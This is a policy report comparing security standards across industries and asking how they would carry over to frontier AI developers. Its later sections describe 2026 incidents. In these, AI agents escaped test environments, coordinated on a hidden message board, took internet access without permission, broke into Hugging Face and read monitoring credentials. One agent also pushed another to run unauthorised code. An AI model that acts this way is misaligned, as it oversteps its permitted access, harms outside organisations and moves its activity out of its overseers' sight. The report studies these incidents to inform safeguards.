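The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to anyone who handles card payments. Online shops prove their compliance partly through regular automated scans by an approved company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested six scanning services on a dummy online shop to which they could add 35 known weaknesses. None of the services fully followed the scanning rules, and shops with major weaknesses could still get a certificate.

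The same researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. A shop chooses and pays its own scanning company, so it has little reason to prefer a strict one. The White House accord leaves AI companies with the same choice.

In the electricity industry, reliability rules became mandatory only after two major blackouts. A blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and utilities responded by setting up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its rules were voluntary until an even larger blackout in 2003 led Congress to make them enforceable in 2005.

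Standards can be inadequate even when a regulator can penalise violations. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. A utility could therefore comply with every rule and still lack some of the recommended protection.

Government-written rules can fall behind too. The Department of Homeland Security administered the US rules for chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 GAO review that found the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for these sites in more than a decade. Some site operators said the guidance no longer applied to them.

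Congress then let the law behind the chemical programme expire in 2023, so officials could no longer enforce its rules, although more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites. Terrorist attacks on US chemical sites were already so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the rules were unnecessary.

FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, could not keep up with the number of companies applying. Some agencies used unapproved services to avoid the delays. A strict check can therefore reduce security if it takes so long that people bypass it.

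### Randomised inspections in California

The best study of whether enforcement reduces harm comes from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more.

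Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has recently gone wrong. Suppose a factory normally has 10 injuries a year but has 16 in a bad year. It will probably have about 10 the next year even without an inspection, so comparing the two years would wrongly credit an inspection with preventing six injuries. Random selection removes this problem because the uninspected factories were just as likely to have had a bad year.

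Levine and his colleagues also measured injuries using insurance claims for injured workers instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors check those logs, so a visit can lead an employer to write down injuries that it used to leave out, and the inspection could then appear to have made the workplace more dangerous. Insurance claims are less likely to change because of an inspection.

All 818 workplaces had to follow the same safety rules, so the study measured the effect of enforcing rules rather than of having them. It also looked at accidents, which do not adapt to new safeguards as thieves do. The result is good reason to believe that inspections can change what companies do, but an AI developer cannot use it to estimate how much theft a similar inspection would prevent.

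### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Evidence on voluntary standards is less encouraging. The US chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and public opinion turned against chemical companies. The main trade association required its members to join.

The original Responsible Care programme had no outside verification, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*. Members reported on their own progress, and the association encouraged them to go at their own pace. In theory it could expel a company for persistently breaking the rules, but it would have struggled to prove such violations without independent checks.

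*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for differences such as plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members improved no faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. A company with a poor record could join and share the programme's good reputation without doing much to earn it.

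Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using regulatory pressure on the parent company, which makes a company more likely to join but, they argued, should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. Using data on 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

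*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, reached a very different result for accidents. It applied a similar method to 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2010 and estimated that membership cut the chance of an accident by 69 per cent. Both results depend on the assumption about what affects an individual plant, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

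One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A shared code may help companies do things that already benefit them, such as learning from each other's accidents, without persuading them to pay for other people's safety. The accident study also covers years after the association introduced outside audits. von Knebel calls the evidence on the programme mixed and thinks much of the benefit came indirectly, through changes in company culture and the spread of knowledge.

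If that explanation is right, a voluntary AI standard would work better against the developer's own losses, such as a competitor stealing its product, than against harm to the public from the same theft.

### Cybersecurity certificates

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on access and protection against malicious software. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. If the scheme caused that difference, its effect would be unusually large for a security or safety standard in any industry.

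Organisations choose whether to apply for certification, and those that do are probably more careful to begin with. Certified companies could therefore have fewer breaches even if certification had no effect. For example, if careful companies had a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and careless ones had a 10 per cent chance, and four in five certified companies were careful compared with one in five of the others, the average chance of a breach would be 3.6 per cent for certified companies and 8.4 per cent for the others.

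- Certified companies: (0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 3.6%
- Uncertified companies: (0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.4%

In this example, the certified companies would have 57 per cent fewer breaches because of selection bias, even though the certificate did nothing. The bias would have to be stronger than this to explain the whole 92 per cent, so the scheme may well do some good, but we cannot tell how much from the insurance figure.

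Surveys are even weaker evidence. In the government's 2024 evaluation, about four in five certified organisations said they were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. But having spent time and money on the certificate may have made them more inclined to say so, and few organisations can tell how many attacks a firewall has stopped.

In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University tested the five controls more directly. They took about 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen at organisations with and without the controls. They found that the controls would fully or partly block attacks on nearly all of the weaknesses. The study avoids selection bias because it did not depend on which companies had applied. However, the researchers assumed that staff kept the controls working, and they looked at the common, simple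 attacks that the scheme is designed to stop. At best, the study supports the case for protection at around SL1 or SL2.

Few good studies test whether companies certified to the ISO 27001 security standard suffer fewer breaches. Most research on the standard examines other outcomes. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016), for example, found no clear improvement in certified companies' business results. This does not show that the standard fails, because a company could become more secure without becoming more profitable. Studies of breaches would also have to account for each company choosing which parts of its business the certificate covers.

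Research on hospitals suggests why a certificate may be a poor guide to security. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period in which they reported 938 data breaches. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology helped more where hospitals had built it into daily work, and even there the benefits took time to appear. The researchers inferred which hospitals had done this from characteristics such as size and ownership, so they may have misjudged some.

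There is better evidence for disclosure laws. US states began at different times to require companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. It compared states that had such a law with states that did not yet have one, which helps to rule out nationwide changes, such as a new kind of fraud, as the explanation. The effect was modest, but the laws did not require any particular security measure.

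### Peer review at nuclear plants

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other plants to inspect and grade each site every couple of years. The chief executives of the operating companies hear one another's grades, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account.

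Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' shared interest in preventing another serious accident at any plant, which could have ended the business for all of them. Annual unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s.

This is a large improvement, but peer review was only one possible cause. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, operators gained experience, and every unplanned shutdown cost the owner money. All US nuclear operators belong to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages engineers to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking its grades against later events.

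The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test of peer pressure in the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that the industry's own pressure worked partly because the regulator backed it. An AI industry body without a regulator would lack that support.

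Fewer emergency shutdowns also do not prove that a catastrophe has become less likely. Shutdowns are a reasonable warning sign, because each one tests the equipment and the staff. But a plant could reduce minor faults while missing a rare combination of failures, and meltdowns are too infrequent to measure the change directly. The mock attacks on nuclear plants are a similar substitute for real attacks, which hardly ever happen.

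### When reporting changes

A rise in recorded breaches is as hard to interpret as a fall. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, breaches of medical records that affected at least 500 people rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while smaller breaches rose by 10 per cent. These increases do not by themselves prove that HIPAA has failed.

But attackers had become much more active. In October 2023 the Office for Civil Rights said large breaches involving hacking had risen by 239 per cent in four years, and ransomware, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, by 278 per cent. Breaches might have risen even faster without the rules. Organisations may also have become better at noticing intruders, which would raise the count even if the number of intrusions stayed the same.

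AI developers would have the same difficulty. Suppose a developer without proper monitoring has four intrusions a year and notices one. A new standard cuts the intrusions to two and improves monitoring enough for staff to notice both. Reported intrusions have doubled, even though actual intrusions have halved. For the first few years, a regulator would do better to track how long intruders stay undetected, or how far they get, than to count reports.

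### How long it would take to measure the effect on AI developers

Even with perfect reporting, there are too few frontier developers to show quickly whether a standard works. Suppose six developers each face a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach every year, and a standard cuts this to 5 per cent. After 35 years, researchers would have 210 developer-years of data (6 × 35) to study.

- Expected breaches if the standard has no effect: 210 × 0.10 = 21
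- Expected breaches if it halves the risk: 210 × 0.05 = 10.5

Luck could move either number up or down, so the researchers need a cut-off. Suppose they decide in advance to call the standard a success if there are 13 breaches or fewer. If the standard has no effect, there is about a 4 per cent chance of that few breaches, which is within the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives (the significance level). If it halves the risk, the chance is 83 per cent, which meets the usual 80 per cent target for power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

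Confirming that the standard works therefore takes about 35 years, or between 30 and 40 depending on the test used. After ten years, the researchers could be confident that it works only if they had seen no more than one breach, and the chance of that is about one in five even if the standard had halved the risk.

This calculation makes the researchers' task look easier than it would be, because it assumes that they already know the risk without the standard. If they had to measure that too, they would need about 60 years of data from before the standard and another 60 from after it. The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent and that attackers don't change, although a single campaign by a foreign intelligence agency could hit several developers at once, and AI will change a great deal in 35 years.

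A more effective standard would show results sooner. If it cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, about eight years would be enough. Researchers could also study something that happens more often, such as the results of test attacks. If testers reached the weights in half of their attempts before the standard and a quarter afterwards, about 25 tests would be enough to confirm the improvement. With one test per developer every three months, that would take roughly a year.

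Test attacks also have limits. Testing one company four times is less informative than testing four companies once each, and a company may learn to defend against the testers' favourite methods. A test team that works for a month is a poor substitute for a spy agency that works for years. But having this evidence after one year would be much better than waiting decades for a count of real thefts.

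### What compliance costs

In the California study, Levine and his colleagues detected no effect of inspections on jobs, sales or company survival, and the inspected workplaces saved money on injuries. Security rules may be less likely to pay for themselves, because a company often saves little by preventing the theft of someone else's data.

In its 2024 rule on CMMC, the Defense Department estimated that a small contractor would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside Level 2 assessment and the related paperwork. This excluded the cost of implementing the 110 controls, which contractors were already required to have in place. For a company with ten employees, the estimate works out to $3,500 per employee each year, but the total would be negligible for a frontier developer.

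Delay is another drawback. Speakers at the CSET workshops on standards said that a new federal workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years to make (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, *Repurposing the Wheel*, 2023). Chemical sites had to use cybersecurity guidance that was about that old. An AI security rule that took a decade to write would describe computers that developers no longer used.

Federal agencies must usually estimate the costs and benefits of a new rule before they impose it. The cost estimate can be fairly reliable, since companies know what they pay auditors and security staff. The benefit is the harm from breaches that the rule prevents, which nobody can observe. A programme like CMMC is therefore hard to defend against complaints about its cost, even if it works.

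The same problem would arise for AI. Suppose a security programme costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious breach from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The programme prevents one breach every 20 years on average, at a cost of $1 billion, so it is worth the money if a breach would do more than $1 billion of harm. If it cuts the chance only to 9 per cent, a breach would have to do more than $5 billion of harm to justify the same spending.

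## Whether AI is enough like those industries

Evidence from hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear reactors helps AI developers only if AI resembles those industries in the ways that made their standards work. Equally dangerous industries can still need different rules. For example, an airliner and a laboratory that stores anthrax could each kill many people, but spare engines, which make airliners safer, would not help a laboratory contain bacteria.

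### Severe harm, few operators and weak incentives

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biology as "security-critical" sectors, because in the worst case each could kill at least thousands of people in a short time. For nuclear power, Ortega cites a 1975 report for the US regulator, which estimated that the worst accident would cause 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. For biology, Ortega cites an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. The AI scenarios are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model that escapes its developer's control.

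The comparison is mostly about how much harm each industry could cause. The worst aviation accident Ortega cites, the 1977 collision at Tenerife, killed 583 people, and only the September 11 attacks brought an aviation death toll into the thousands. The Chernobyl accident killed 24 people within about a month, while the estimated 4,000 cancer deaths would come much later. The lack of an AI catastrophe is therefore not enough reason to exempt AI from similar rules. But grouping AI with these industries depends on forecasts, and Ortega accepted that the models publicly available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger. The break-ins of 2026 are stronger evidence, though the reported damage was to computer systems and data.

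Two other similarities support the comparison, though Ortega does not rely on them. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator could inspect each company closely, which it could not do for every shop that takes card payments. Developers also have the same weak incentive to protect outsiders that Mitch and colleagues found had led to the older regimes.

The number of operators may not stay small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. Licensing the original developer does not control what others do with a model once its weights are public. Ortega leaves open-weight models out of the proposal.

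Ortega's argument supports borrowing one kind of standard, incident reporting. Before public release, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to threats such as biological weapons and large cyber attacks. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the document. A government agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to change their procedures.

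Nuclear operators already report faults that hurt nobody. In 2024, one US plant reported that its secondary containment had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. An AI developer would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release.

### Weights copy perfectly

A copy of a model's weights is as good as the original. A thief who takes a fifth of a plant's uranium has a fifth of it, but a thief who takes one of a developer's five copies has the whole model. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing the model is about 5 per cent:

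1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

Access lists, barriers and two-person approval still work despite this difference because they keep unauthorized people from reaching the weights. Stocktaking needs to change, since a developer would have to track every copy of the weights and every time someone reads one.

Plans to limit the damage after a model is stolen mostly fail. Ortega's examples of limiting damage in other fields include the closure of US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and Singapore's containment of SARS within 11 weeks in 2003. But a government can't shut down a stolen model running on computers it can't find, and the thief can make more copies in the meantime. Work with dangerous pathogens is the closest parallel, because someone can grow more of a pathogen from a small sample. Its containment rules are therefore a better guide than the nuclear industry's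 stocktaking.

Perfect copying helps a developer that still controls its models. An aircraft maker has to repair a fault in each aircraft separately, whereas a developer can withdraw a faulty model from all its own computers. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### Know-how in people and documents

Limits on outgoing data and fences protect a file in a known place, but training methods aren't confined to one, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave them separate insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level targets the same class of attacker as the matching level for model weights.

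| Level | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on the network and on important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; sensitivity labels on documents; an insider-threat programme |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments; review of staff publications; strict rules on foreign travel |
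| ISL5 | No employee in more than one top compartment; no remote work on protected methods; living quarters on site |

A compartment is a set of secrets that only named people may see, so a spy who gets into one does not learn the secrets in the others. The levels draw on the judgement of 20 experts, who disagreed most about the expensive measures. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered shielding and soundproofing essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

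A very valuable idea can be easy to steal. Participants in the study said that someone could reveal a method as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, in an overheard phone call. But a thief without enough computing power and skilled engineers may be unable to use a stolen method, and some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks. A developer therefore has to decide which secrets will stay valuable long enough to be worth protecting.

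Need-to-know rules, exit procedures and insider-threat programmes carry over to AI developers with little change. Strict compartments need more adaptation because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and separating them could prevent discoveries. The SL5 draft's bandwidth cap does not protect these ideas, because any small secret can be sent out within the cap.

### A short record of losses

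AI's short history is most a problem for standards that depend on known failure rates. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and engineers have no reliable figure for how often a frontier model will cause serious harm. Standards based on scenarios, such as the design basis threat, can still be used because experts can describe a plausible attack before anyone has carried it out.

Nuclear regulators also had to start without a long record. The 1975 estimate of the worst accident came four years before Three Mile Island. According to Ortega, after that accident the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began calculating explicit probabilities for different failures.

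AI developers could build a record faster because they can store what their models do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. This rate is a poor guide to other tests because all six cases depended on a mistake in how the tests were set up.

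The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until it searched its records in July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A reporting rule would have achieved little without a requirement to read the logs as well.

### Models that change faster than the rules

Rules take years to write even in nuclear power, where the equipment changes slowly. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. A developer that produced a new model every six months would have produced ten in those five years. Ortega points out that OpenAI's rating of the cyber and weapons risks from its frontier models rose from low to medium in about seven months.

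Regulators approve aircraft by type, but approving one AI model and assuming that its successors are similar would therefore fail. Anthropic's incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic warns that these cases were not a controlled comparison, but they are a good reason to test each new model.

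Detailed lists of software controls need frequent revision for the same reason. Rules about buildings, staff and incident reporting last longer because they depend less on which model a company runs. Developers can therefore start early, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, without knowing what the models of 2028 will be like.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Most older standards assume that the thing they protect will stay where people put it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

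| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service, which later becomes an unauthorised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after the service fails; they later rebuild it, which also erases the messages |
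| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, traces the attack to its own agents and announces it |

About 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

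The organisation failed to put together the pieces of the warning that its people had. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Their staff fixed the security faults they had found, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI had also run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and noted that OpenAI's report did not settle which standards the industry should adopt.

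### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three other developers disclosed break-ins with a simpler cause. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was testing the developers' models for hacking skills in environments that should have been closed, but the models could reach the internet.

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, a week after it began its search. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular. It accepted that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped expose the mistake sooner. It has since reported a fourth incident.

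Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal published the story in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so Google had known for about seven weeks. Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time. Kerns (2026) thought the details pointed to human error, in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

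Less is known about Meta's case. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, attributes it to the same kind of misconfigured test. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyber attack.

One supplier's mistake affected at least three developers, which made it a common-cause failure across much of the industry. Inspectors who examined only the developers' own buildings and networks could easily have missed it, so a standard would have to cover testing firms too. Irregular did have expertise, and Thiergart and colleagues thank its chief technology officer for contributing to the SL5 draft.

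### What the incidents showed about standards

Many of the failures in these incidents were familiar from other industries. Staff let work continue after an alarm, companies did not check a supplier's set-up, and one team did not know what another had seen. Existing rules on suppliers, network boundaries and incident response address all of these failures, so the incidents are a good argument for applying those rules to AI.

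Standards need to change how they decide what to protect. NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do, and a test environment full of fictional companies seems to contain little worth stealing. In these tests, however, the agent inside the environment endangered people outside it. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models.

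Laboratory rules already cover dangers that come from inside the facility. Ortega notes that US laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

Approval just before public release also comes too late. OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the attack to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. OpenAI's later proposal to require safety cases during training partly addresses this problem.

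Ortega's reporting rule has the same weakness because it applies only from public release, though Ortega accepts that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents access the internet without authorisation. If the rule had covered internal tests, OpenAI would have had to report this about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because it would have contradicted any claim that the agents could not get online. Transformer reported that California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report even the attack.

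AI incident investigators also lack the powers that investigators in older industries have. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. Ortega proposes giving a government agency a legal right to similar access, citing the NRC's power to investigate nuclear operators.

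The first revision of the SL5 draft is dated two months before the first message on OpenAI's board. It has no measures specific to misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Thiergart and colleagues expect later revisions to address such models more directly.

A properly isolated network would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not by itself have kept them out of OpenAI's research computers, which were on the same side of the barrier. Isolation also has to be tested, since Anthropic mistakenly thought its models had no internet access.

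### Treating an AI system as an insider

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, propose adapting the methods organisations use to manage the risk from their own staff. Martin is a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the same definition applies to an AI system.

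Protection can be divided into three parts. Pre-trust measures apply before someone gets access, in-trust measures apply afterwards, and foundations such as governance and workplace culture support both. Several measures for employees have rough equivalents for AI.

| Stage | Measure for an employee | Possible equivalent for an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trust | Check work history | Read the model's documentation and test results |
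| Pre-trust | Check for a criminal record | Consult a register of past misbehaviour, perhaps kept by a government institute |
| Pre-trust | Look for debts or dangerous associates | Look for corrupt or unreliable training data |
| In-trust | Monitor computer use | Monitor the system's actions and stop it from accumulating access |
| In-trust | Encourage colleagues to report concerns | Have models from different suppliers check one another |

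Access limits and monitoring carry over best to AI models, since neither depends on motive. Some checks are easier on a model than on a person, because a developer can test a model thousands of times and read its records without intruding on an employee's private life.

The comparison is much weaker on intent. Insider-threat programmes look for grievances, money problems and divided loyalties. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and in most cases the models had treated real companies as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Screening for a motive like greed or revenge would not have found either problem.

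Punishment is no substitute, because a model has no job or freedom to lose. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, or who should answer for it instead. They suggest deterring outsiders who might try to manipulate the system. A standard could also make a named executive responsible for what each system does, as US rules do for defence contractors' insider-threat programmes.

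Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, and no similar body of research exists for AI systems. But Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on human insiders as flimsy, so a developer that copied personnel security would adopt some methods that nobody has properly tested on people.

One of the differences they described is now out of date. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, and that people assigned any teamwork. A year later, OpenAI's agents were dividing up work that nobody had assigned. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A two-person rule would therefore be unreliable if two copies of the same model gave the approvals. One approval would have to come from a person, or at least from a model with different weaknesses.

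Running many copies of one model also changes what happens when vetting fails. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,200 employees are untrustworthy, and its vetting test catches 90 per cent of untrustworthy candidates. On average, two get through. If one untrustworthy model runs as 1,200 agents, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,200 get through. A developer would need access limits that still hold when every copy misbehaves at once.
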